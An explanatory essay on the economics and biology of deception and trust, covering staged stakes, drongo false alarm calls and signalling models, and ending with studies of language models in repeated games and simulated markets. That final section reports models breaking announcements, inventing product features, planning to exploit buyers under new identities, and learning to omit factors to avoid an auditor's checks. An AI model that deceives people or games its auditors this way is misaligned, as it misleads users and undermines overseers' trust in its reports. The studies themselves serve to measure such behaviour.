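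### Starting with small stakes

People who aren't sure whether to trust someone often start with something small. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found conditions under which this is best for both sides. Their model reverses Sobel's by giving the hidden type to the receiver instead of the sender.

In one of their examples, a manufacturer who knows how strong demand is recommends a price to a retailer, who then sets whatever price he likes. The retailer may share the manufacturer's aims, or he may be biased and want a higher price than she does. If she thinks he is likely to misuse her information, she will stop giving it. A biased retailer may therefore follow her recommendations for a while so that she keeps informing him.

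Suppose that the right price is either 0 or 1, and that a biased retailer wants to charge 1 more than that. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual price and the price it wants. The biased retailer therefore loses 1 if he sets the price the manufacturer wants. If the manufacturer tells him nothing, he has to guess, and he loses ¼ on average. With two periods of equal importance, he would ignore her wishes immediately, because he would gain 1 in the first period and lose only ¼ in the second. He is willing to follow her wishes in the first period only if the second counts at least four times as much. The best arrangement puts 20% of the total stakes in the first period and 80% in the second.

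The larger his bias, the smaller the share of the stakes that should come in the first period. If he wanted to charge 2 more than she did, he would lose 4 by behaving well. The second period would then have to count 16 times as much as the first, leaving only about 6% of the stakes in the first period.

The manufacturer also has to believe that telling the truth is worthwhile. In the example with a bias of 1, she tells the truth as long as she thinks the retailer is at most 50% likely to charge the higher price. Suppose she initially thinks he is 75% likely to be biased. In equilibrium, a biased retailer charges the higher price in the first period with probability two-thirds, so the overall chance of the higher price is 50% and she tells the truth. If he charges the price she wants, she lowers her estimate of the chance that he is biased to 50%, and she tells the truth again.

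She doesn't try to expose a biased retailer at the start, because she would rather keep informing him than have him guess. Atakan and colleagues find that when more periods are available, both sides prefer to spread the stakes over as many as possible. If the retailer's bias may be large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise quickly near the end.

The online experiment in *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* supports part of this. One treatment had equal stakes in every period, while in three others the stakes started small and grew at different speeds. Agents had more reason to protect their reputations when the stakes started smaller, and principals earned more than they did with equal stakes.

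The retailer has something to lose, because he needs the information. An enemy needs nothing from an honest relationship, so small early stakes affect her differently. She gives up little by telling the truth while the stakes are small, as did the eBay seller who completed seven auctions before his fraud. But small stakes also limit what she can gain by lying immediately, and in equilibrium she can't gain more than that by waiting.

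The two-period game shows how these effects balance. The total weight is 6 in each case, half of the senders are enemies, and each enemy plays her best response to the receiver she faces. If receivers ignored all reports, an enemy would earn 1.5 and a receiver 4.5.

| | Stakes of 3 and 3 | Stakes of 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's earnings against careful receivers | 2.06 | 1.91 |
| Careful receiver's average earnings | 4.71 | 4.65 |
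| Enemy's earnings against receivers who expect a constant rate of lying | 2.44 | 3.53 |
| Average earnings of such a receiver | 4.65 | 4.13 |

Starting with a small stake slightly reduces what an enemy can take from a careful receiver, but the receiver doesn't benefit overall, because he also has to distrust his friends more when the large stake arrives. Starting small harms a receiver who expects a constant rate of lying. One true report about something minor makes him trust the sender when the stake is large, and he ends up worse off than if he had never listened to anyone.

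## A bird that steals food with false alarms

Some receivers in the Paris experiment worked out when an enemy was likely to lie. Animals probably don't reason this way about a caller, but they can learn from experience which calls to ignore. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gets some of its food by deceiving animals that can learn this way.

Drongos catch most of their insects themselves, but they also follow animals that dig for food, such as meerkats and birds called southern pied babblers. A drongo perches above them and gives an alarm call when it sees a predator, which sends them fleeing to cover. Sometimes it gives an alarm call when there is no predator but a babbler has just found good food. The babbler flees, and the drongo takes the food. Biologists call this deception whether or not the drongo understands that it is misleading anyone.

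### Thefts in the Kalahari

*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports a study of 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. The researchers saw 688 attempts to steal food in 847.5 hours of observation, about one every 74 minutes. Stolen food made up 23% of the drongos' intake by weight. Drongos also steal by attacking other animals, so false alarms account for only part of this figure.

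Drongos have other reasons to stay near these animals. Baigrie reports in *Mutualism benefits and the evolution of an interspecific sentry call* that they spend about 29% of their foraging time following other species and get a further 10% of their food by catching prey that those species disturb.

Each drongo had between 9 and 32 different alarm calls, with an average of 17. Across all the drongos, the researchers recorded 51 types of call in false alarms. Six were the drongos' own, and the other 45 imitated the alarms of other species. Drongos used only imitations in 42% of false alarms and combined them with their own calls in another 27%.

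A listener can't recognise a false alarm by its sound. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* describes an earlier study in which Flower found no difference in structure between drongos' true and false alarms. Babblers and meerkats were equally likely to abandon their food when he played them recordings of either.

### When it pays to flee

Suppose that fleeing costs a babbler f, that ignoring a real predator costs it L on average, and that a share p of the alarms it hears are false. If it always flees, it pays f each time. If it never flees, it pays nothing when the alarm is false and L when the alarm is true, or (1 − p)L on average. Fleeing is therefore best as long as

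p < 1 − f/L

If f is 1 and L is 100, the babbler does better to flee unless more than 99% of alarms are false. National Geographic reports that Flower's drongos gave more false alarms than true ones, but with values like these the babblers were still right to flee.

L is less than the value of the babbler's life, because a hawk may miss or choose another victim. If the babbler's life is worth 2,000 needless flights and an ignored predator catches it one time in 20, L is 100. The amount the babbler loses by fleeing, f, depends on what it leaves behind. If an unusually large insect raises f to 10, the babbler should flee only if fewer than 90% of alarms are false.

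A babbler should also consider when drongos give false alarms. Suppose half of all alarms are false, but drongos give the false ones only when a babbler has a large insect, while real predators appear at any time. A babbler seldom has a large insect, so nearly all the alarms it hears while holding one will be false. If it assumes that only half of them are, it makes much the same mistake as the receivers in Paris who expected a constant rate of lying.

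Tufted capuchin monkeys give false predator alarms to distract members of their own group from food, and listeners often ignore alarms in such situations. In *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) asked whether listeners heard a difference between false and genuine alarms or relied on context. They found little difference between the calls, which suggests that listeners rely on context.

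The evidence from another species is less clear. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports that these monkeys gave apparently deceptive alarms more often when competition for food was high, but that listeners also responded most often then. The researchers caution that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress, in which case it would not be deceptive.

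### A thief that keeps watch

Babblers also put up with drongos because a drongo on a perch can watch for hawks, which a babbler can't easily do while searching the sand. The drongo repeats a quiet call every few seconds, so the babblers know it is there.

Radford, Bell and colleagues (2010), in *Singing for Your Supper*, compared how babblers behaved in the two minutes before and after a drongo began to keep watch. With a drongo present, they looked up less often, spread out more widely and caught more prey. Drongos might have arrived when there was more prey, so the researchers also played recordings of the quiet call to eight groups of babblers, which caught more food than when they heard only background noise. The effects were generally weaker than when another babbler kept watch, but they make up for some of the food drongos steal.

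Baigrie studied sociable weavers, the small birds that most often accompany the drongos. He pointed out that the earlier experiments had not compared the watch call with other bird calls, so he also played the weavers a drongo's territorial call and the song of another species. The watch call attracted weavers, led them to spend more time feeding, and made them return to feeding sooner after an alarm.

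Weavers that relied on a drongo's watch call were no more likely to flee from its next false alarm. The call therefore seems to help the drongo by attracting more birds to steal from rather than by making them more trusting. According to the FitzPatrick Institute of African Ornithology, where some of this research took place, drongos also give the call as an "all clear" after their own false alarms. Their victims can then go back to finding food, and the drongo may steal some of it.

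### How a call wears out

When an animal hears the same alarm repeatedly and nothing happens, it responds less and less. Biologists call this habituation. (Repeated false alerts may have the same effect on troops.)

Flower and colleagues tested this on 22 babblers. They gave each babbler food and then played three alarms at 20-minute intervals. Each babbler heard four of these series, three days apart. In two series, all three alarms were the same call, either the drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's alarm. In the other two, the first two alarms were one of these calls and the third was the other.

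Babblers went back to their food sooner after the third alarm when all three were the same, but stayed away about as long as before when the third was different. This happened whichever call came first, so the babblers had not become tired of alarms in general.

Each false alarm therefore makes the next one less likely to get the drongo food. Suppose a drongo has a 50% chance of getting food the first time it uses a call, and each use multiplies the chance for that call's next use by 0.7. By the sixth use, the chance is 8%. The table shows how many items of food the drongo can expect if it uses one call or alternates among several, assuming that babblers judge each call separately and don't forget.

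| False alarms | One call | Two calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| No limit | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

A drongo with only one type of alarm call gains almost nothing by doubling its false alarms from six to twelve. Biologists call a benefit like this frequency-dependent, because it shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common. Having more types of call slows the decline, but even six types eventually lose their effect in this example. In nature, a call may become effective again if the drongo stops using it for a while or if babblers hear it when there is a real predator.

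If babblers can't tell individual drongos apart, one drongo's false alarm also makes the same call less useful to neighbouring drongos.

Imitation helps a drongo because it can benefit from other birds' honest alarms. The listener's threshold allows up to L/f − 1 false alarms for each true alarm with the same sound. With f = 1 and L = 100, a drongo can give up to 99 false starling alarms for every true one, whether a starling or a drongo gave the true one.

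In another experiment, Flower and colleagues played different calls to 20 babblers. The babblers stayed away from their food longer after imitations of starling and babbler alarms than after the drongo's own alarm. The researchers suggest that starlings may be reliable callers. Babblers may also have learned to distrust the drongo's own alarm, though the experiment didn't test this.

They responded no more strongly to imitations of their own alarm than to imitations of the starling's. Yet in the wild, drongos that could imitate a species' alarm used it more often when stealing from that species than from others. Flower and colleagues suggest that matching the alarm to the target species may be a reliable rule of thumb for a bird that steals from many species, since the call that works best probably changes with recent use.

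Drongos use false alarms in only some thefts. According to a University of Cape Town summary of another study by Flower, they used them most often to take small items from larger species, which are hard to rob by force. False alarms were no more likely to succeed than attacks, but a drongo could still attack after a false alarm failed, so using them raised its overall success. The summary suggests that drongos may save false alarms for when they help most, because overuse would make them ineffective. If so, their choice is like the one the British faced with their double agents, except that a drongo has many calls to use up.

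### Changing the call after a failure

The researchers also observed 151 occasions when a drongo tried again to steal from the same target. The drongos changed the type of alarm 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it if the last attempt had failed, and after a failure, those that changed their alarm were more likely to get food than those that repeated it.

Both differences were only just statistically significant, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.045, and the comparison of success rates rests on 60 attempts. The drongos also chose when to change calls, and may have done so more often when other conditions favoured them, such as a longer gap since the last attempt. The playback experiment is better evidence that varying the calls works, because the researchers decided which calls each babbler heard. However, it measured how long babblers stayed away from their food, not whether a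 drongo would have got it.

Flower and colleagues expect that varying its calls may not work for a drongo indefinitely. Listeners might get used to all of its calls, or they might learn to recognise the bird itself. A drongo with 17 calls is a little like an eBay seller with 17 accounts, who can escape a bad record only as long as nobody links the accounts.

### Listeners who judge the caller

Siberian jays do distinguish between callers. They live in family groups, and intruding neighbours sometimes give the alarm for a perched hawk when there is none, to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recordings of this alarm to breeding jays in northern Sweden while the jays fed alone.

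| Caller | Average time before leaving the food |
|---|---|
| Former group member | 0.3 seconds |
| Neighbour | 20 seconds |
| Stranger | 9 or 15 seconds, in two experiments |
| No alarm | 45 seconds |

Jays left almost immediately when they heard a former group member, even though they had lived apart for two to five years. They met their neighbours about once a day but responded to them no faster than to strangers. Living in the same group seems to have mattered more than familiarity, although only 12 birds heard former group members.

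The researchers observed false alarms about every fifth day and a perched hawk about once every eight and a half months, or roughly 52 false alarms for each hawk. If each hawk caused one alarm, about 98% of alarms would be false. At that rate, fleeing is worthwhile only if ignoring a hawk harms a jay more than 53 times as much as a needless flight. The researchers didn't measure either harm, so their results can't show whether jays that were slow to leave were making the right choice.

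Judging callers separately lets a jay keep the benefit of honest alarms without fleeing from every false one. But a jay with young may still have to respond to callers it distrusts. In an earlier experiment, breeders feeding with juveniles all left at once when they heard a stranger's alarm. Cunha and Griesser think that juveniles learn what the alarm means by watching adults respond to it. If so, neighbours can still profit from false alarms when juveniles are present.

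### A signal with two audiences

The listener's threshold explains why animals tolerate false signals, but not why signallers keep mixing them with honest ones. *Why Animals Lie* (Rowell, Ellner and Reeve, 2006) presents a model in which signallers can continue to deceive listeners who still believe their signals.

Earlier models had one signaller and one receiver. As The New York Times (2006) explained, Rowell added a second receiver because animals usually signal in public, and the signaller may have a different relationship with each listener. The signaller can be honest or dishonest, and each receiver can treat the signal as honest or not. The model also assumes that animals shift towards whichever behaviour currently benefits them more, through learning or natural selection.

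An example shows how a second listener can make a difference. Suppose half of territory owners are strong and half are weak, and each can signal strength or weakness. A rival gains 2 by attacking a weak owner and loses 1 by attacking a strong one. A weak owner loses 2 if the rival attacks.

When the rival is the only listener, weak owners do best to signal strength, so the rival can't use the signal to distinguish them from strong owners. Attacking gains the rival 0.5 on average, so it attacks every owner.

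Suppose a neighbour also listens and helps owners that signal weakness. Its help is worth 1 to a weak owner. A weak owner that signals honestly loses 2 to the rival and gains 1 from the neighbour, for a total of −1. If it bluffs, it gets no help and loses 2 only if the rival attacks. Bluffing therefore does as well as honesty if rivals attack half of the owners that signal strength.

Rivals will attack only some of the owners that signal strength if attacking is no better than staying away. This happens when half of the weak owners bluff. One third of the owners that signal strength are then weak, so a rival that attacks has a one-third chance of gaining 2 and a two-thirds chance of losing 1, which balance out. The signal is still informative, because two thirds of the owners that give it are strong. If more weak owners bluffed, rivals would attack more often and bluffers would gain less.

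Unlike the liar in the break-even rule, the bluffing owner immediately loses something, the neighbour's help, whether or not the rival ever discovers the truth. This depends on the rival and the neighbour hearing the same signal. If the owner could signal weakness to the neighbour in private, it would always bluff to the rival.

Drongos also call in public, where several species may hear the same alarm. The field studies did not test whether this limits how often drongos give false alarms. Habituation could explain that limit even if only one babbler were listening.

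### What the drongo needs to understand

A person who changes a story that has stopped working usually understands that the listener no longer believes it. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others "theory of mind". Flower and colleagues note that some researchers see flexible deception by animals as evidence of a similar ability. On this view, a drongo changes its call because it realises that the babbler no longer believes the old one.

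But a drongo could do the same without knowing what a babbler believes, by following a simple rule. The researcher Emery, quoted in National Geographic (2014), suggested "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating what worked and changing what didn't. A drongo sees at once whether its target has dropped the food, so it could learn this by trial and error. Young drongos also follow adults on thefts and then give false alarms themselves. Natural selection could favour the rule too, because drongos that followed it would get more food.

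Flower leans towards a simple explanation. He told Live Science, in *Sly Birds Cleverly 'Cry Wolf' to Steal Food*, that a rule of thumb could account for the switching.

Drongos don't seem to follow win-stay, lose-shift strictly. If the 60 attempts in the comparison of success rates were all the attempts that followed a failure, drongos must also have changed calls after more than half of their successes. A looser rule would fit better, such as changing the call most of the time and more often after a failure.

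Observing more changes after failures wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict them. A better test would be to let one drongo watch another fail with a particular call, then see whether the observer avoids that call with the same babbler despite not having failed itself. Even if it did, it might only have learned that the call no longer produced food, without any idea of what the babbler believed.

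## Language models that make announcements in repeated games

A drongo may change its alarm call after a failure because it learns by trial and error, without calculating the later consequences of lying. How honest such a learner becomes depends on how soon and how often it loses something by lying.

The dealer earns 10 a month from honest trade and could gain 50 by lying. With δ at 0.9 and a detection chance of 0.6, her expected loss under the break-even rule is 54, so the lie doesn't pay. But that loss is spread over many months. A learner that credited each choice only with its earnings over the next two years would estimate the loss at just under 50 and would go on lying.

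Rare losses are also hard to learn from. Suppose a lie gains 1 but has a 2% chance of costing 100. It loses 1 on average, yet two learners in three will tell their first 20 lies without anyone catching them. If most lies cost 100 by the next day, the same learners would stop after a few attempts. (A learner can also become too honest. If it has bad luck with its first lie, it may never try another, even where lying pays.)

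### Learners and reputations

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), an early study, shows how slowly a liar can gain a reputation for dishonesty. Its software agents talked in pairs about how honest they and the others were, and each tried to appear honest. Most liars had a 10% chance per lie of "blushing", which revealed the lie, so a listener needed to hear seven lies to have an even chance of seeing a blush. Liars also made their lies harder to spot by repeating the listener's own opinion with a slight change.

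These agents learned whom to trust, but they couldn't learn to lie less, because the researchers fixed how often each one lied. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses an adviser that uses reinforcement learning to adjust its messages according to the payoffs they bring. The person it advises always responds in the best way. If the two want the same thing, the adviser learns to be informative even if its messages carry no information at first.

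If an adviser learns without looking ahead and its interests differ from those of the person it advises, its behaviour never settles down. A roofer who learned this way would find that she earned more by adding a little to her estimates, but once the owner allowed for it, she would have to try something else. Calvano and colleagues find that the resulting cycles keep the messages highly informative, with higher payoffs than any equilibrium of the one-off game. Such an adviser can therefore tell people more than a fully rational one would.

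*The Confidence Game* (2026) considers an AI agent that earns a reward whenever a user delegates a task to it, so it has to weigh that immediate reward against its future reputation. The paper notes that most models of reputation assume the receiver learns about the sender whatever the receiver does. That may not hold here, since a user who does a task himself may never find out whether the agent could have done it.

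### Five players, six games and ten rounds

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested what language models do when they can announce one thing and do another. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Five players took part in each game, and every round had three steps:

1. Each player privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce.
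2. The players made their announcements in turn, and each could see the earlier ones.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each player chose its action in private.

The players then learned what everyone had done and earned. Each wrote a short assessment of the others and rated its trust in them from 1 to 5. These notes became part of its instructions for the next round. The announcements were cheap talk, and the players had instructions to maximize their own outcome.

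The table shows how often players broke their announcements when all five were the same model. Each percentage covers 1,000 announcements, from 20 repetitions of ten rounds.

| Game | Main rule | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, whatever they order | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out earns 10 if at most two go and loses 5 otherwise | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
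| Tragedy of the Commons | Players keep the fish they catch, but get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | A volunteer gets 0 and the others 1, but all lose 5 if nobody volunteers | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Tokens paid into a pool grow by half, and everyone shares the pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward, and effort is costly | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

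No model was honest or dishonest in every game. The incentives explain part of the variation. In Weakest Link, if everyone announces the highest effort and follows through, each player earns 5, and a player who instead makes less effort earns less. Claude's players kept every announcement and earned 5 in every round.

Breaking an agreement is more tempting in the Diner's Dilemma. Ordering the expensive dish always earns a diner 3.8 more in that round than ordering the cheap one. But each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner that broke an agreement to order the cheap dish would gain 3.8 once and then lose 1 in every later round if the others retaliated permanently. Under the break-even rule, it should keep the agreement if it expects at least four more rounds.

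The experiment doesn't test this prediction directly, because Shi and colleagues didn't vary the length of the game or tell the players how long it would last. The instructions for the first round didn't mention later rounds. A more direct test would tell the players how likely another round was. Players who followed the rule could keep the agreement if the chance was at least 79%, and would break it if the chance was lower.

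### Broken announcements that were not lies

A player that breaks an announcement may have meant it at the time, so Shi and colleagues checked whether the player's private plan had already described the action it later took. This was true of nearly all the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke in the Diner's Dilemma, but of only 4.5% of those that GPT-5.2 broke in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A player that offers to volunteer has a good reason to change its mind after hearing others offer too.

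Private plans are imperfect evidence of what a model was going to do. The model writes them on request, and Shi and colleagues warn that they may not reflect the process behind its choices. A player also hears the earlier announcements before making its own, so it can depart from its plan without intending to deceive. In 22% of cases in the bar game, Claude's players announced something other than their plan and then did what they had announced. Some of them may have changed their plans before making the announcement.

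Some announcements did no harm even though the players never meant to keep them. GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost every announcement in the Diner's Dilemma, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2's players promised to order the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2. Llama's players announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so each earned 2.99. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a misleading announcement as deception only if the player has something to gain from it, which would probably exclude Llama's.

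GPT-5.2's promises probably deceived few players either. Its players gave one another an average trust rating of 1.17, close to the minimum, and all ordered the expensive dish despite their promises. Their announcements were much like babbling, except that players could have predicted one another's orders by expecting the opposite of what each announced.

### How the players changed over ten rounds

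Shi and colleagues identified four patterns over time. The table gives examples of each, with the average payoff in the first and last rounds.

| Pattern | Model and game | Broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Payoff, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| Quick fall | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% | 2.00 to 2.00 |
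| Quick fall | GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% | 5.12 to 5.03 |
| Quick fall | Claude, Public Goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% | 5.00 to 6.07 |
| Slow fall | Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% | 0.00 to 1.34 |
| Slow fall | Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% | 2.08 to 2.65 |
| Rise | GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% | −0.12 to −1.53 |

In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, all five Claude players promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. In later rounds they still ordered the expensive dish but usually admitted it. Neither the false promises nor the honesty gained them anything, which suggests that Claude did not change because it learned that honesty was more profitable.

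In Public Goods, Claude's players did cooperate more as they became more honest. They contributed nothing to the pool in the first round and an average of about two of their five tokens in the last. GPT-5.2's players became just as honest, but mostly by announcing truthfully that they would contribute nothing. Of these two groups, only Claude's players used the trust they built to earn more.

Keeping an agreement is easier to justify in this game than at dinner. A player that held back all its tokens while the others contributed theirs would gain 3.5 once. If the others then permanently stopped contributing, it would lose 2.5 in each later round, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile if at least two more rounds follow.

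The quick falls may also have a simpler cause. Players could read in their second-round notes that they had met before and could meet again. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning that the game was repeated, rather than from seeing the results of broken promises. Either explanation would fit a player that takes its reputation into account, but only learning from the results of broken promises is trial and error.

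Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 broke more announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma because it learned to rely on other players' willingness to volunteer. Even if it did, the average payoff of the GPT-5.2 players fell. Each player can gain 1 by letting someone else volunteer, but if none of the five volunteers, each loses 5.

These changes also lasted only as long as the game. The researchers didn't train the models during the experiment, so each player carried only its notes from one round to the next, and it started each new repetition without any. Claude's players broke every announcement in the first round of all 20 Diner's Dilemma repetitions, regardless of how the previous one had ended. A model trained on the payoffs from thousands of such games might behave quite differently.

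### Players that others can exploit

Shi and colleagues also had different models play together. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players earned an average of 0.82 a round when it spoke first, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude players, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The results with Claude are consistent with its players always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about half of the rounds.

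The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else, earning 0.23 among GPT-5.2 players and −0.10 among Claude players.

By contrast, GPT-5.2 and Claude earned 2 each when they played together. At first, both usually promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4, although they never began to cooperate.

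Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. But when all five players were Llamas, they all announced the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one. Llama may have tended to order the cheap dish whatever the other players announced. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with another result, in which two Llamas playing with three GPT-5.2 players earned 2.85 more than the others.

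A payoff gap doesn't always mean that one player has exploited another. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in the bar game as small, but their full results show that some were among the largest in the experiment. One Claude player among four Llamas earned 7.40 when it spoke first and 8.55 when it spoke last, while the Llamas earned about 0.04. The Llamas lost nothing by this, because they earned about as little in groups of five Llamas, where they almost always stayed at home.

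In the Diner's Dilemma, however, the gap did come at Llama's expense. The others had little reason to stop breaking their word, because a player that keeps ordering the cheap dish afterward doesn't punish them.

The results may not hold for longer games or for other models, including the newer ones all three companies have since released. A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), examines single encounters, but its researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of repetition.

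### Sellers who lose sales after lying

Other experiments have given models more to lose by lying. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four older language models write product listings in a simulated market. The models knew only some of each product's real features and competed with similar products. When the researchers pressed them to compete, the models invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, even with an instruction to be honest.

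The researchers then let buyers' complaints lower a seller's star rating, which reduced that seller's later sales. This penalty hardly changed how much the sellers made up, although it should have given them a reason to be more honest.

After a seller's rating fell, the researchers gave the seller a short note with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty, but combined with the penalty it reduced the invented share by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. When the researchers removed the note once the rating recovered, the sellers started inventing features again, but the improvement lasted when the note stayed in place after the first fall.

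This fits the idea that delayed losses are hard to learn from. A seller's rating fell after the sale, so the seller had to work out which of its choices was responsible, and the note pointed it to its own behaviour. Telling sellers in every round that false claims would reduce their sales was less effective, and the invented share stayed near one half.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but the sellers may partly have been following a hint in the note. When a version of the note appeared in every round, even sellers who could lie without any penalty became more honest. The experiment had no group that received the original note at the same times but without the penalty. Such a group would have helped separate the two explanations.

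Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a penalty built into the sale. Their buyers and sellers were all copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product described honestly and $6 on a low-quality one described as high-quality. In one version of the market, only buyers' ratings discouraged lying. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, which was a deposit of $8. A buyer who paid $1 to challenge the description received the deposit if the description proved false.

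With a warrant, lying stops paying once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false descriptions, even if the seller doesn't care about its reputation. On average, sellers made 45.8 misrepresented sales per run with ratings alone (about 13% of all sales) and 14.0 when warrants were available (about 3%). Sellers also earned more with warrants because buyers bought more.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times and the results varied widely. In further runs, sellers could talk to one another and heard about financial pressures such as rising fees. Misrepresented sales then averaged only 7 to 10 with ratings alone. Warrants reduced them to one or none under two kinds of pressure, but made little difference in a price war.

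The researchers also asked sellers in the market without warrants about their plans. Every seller planned to take advantage of buyers before leaving, and 63% planned to return under a new identity, as eBay sellers could. Only 16% planned to exploit the delay before ratings appeared. Sellers may have got some of these ideas from the questions, and most sales were honest despite the sellers' plans.

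### Remembering and checking what others said

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty copies of GPT-5-mini competed for resources for up to 40 turns. The players could announce whom they would attack next, and they had a record of who had kept their word. They all lost if they used up a shared natural resource. Players made false announcements even without permission to lie. When they were given permission, they bluffed more often about whom they would attack, but most of the additional lies were not surprise attacks on players they had promised to leave alone.

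When players could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the share of games that ended in collapse fell from 13% to zero, though players attacked each other about as often as before. The record may have made players more honest, or it may only have helped them decide which announcements to ignore. Either could explain the drop in collapses, so the drop isn't evidence for one over the other.

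*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) varied detection more directly. Five language models reported which factors had influenced a result, and an auditor checked some of the reports. Under one rule, the auditor was more likely to check a factor if the model gave it more weight, so a model could avoid a check by reporting that the factor had no influence. Over several rounds, the models left out more real factors under this rule than when the chance of a check didn't depend on what they reported.

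The difference was clearest for the two strongest models, in longer games where cumulative feedback made the incentive easier to follow. According to the paper, these results are evidence of the direction of the effect but don't prove that the models had found the best strategy. They are consistent with trial-and-error learning, but the feedback helped the models learn to avoid the auditor rather than to be honest.
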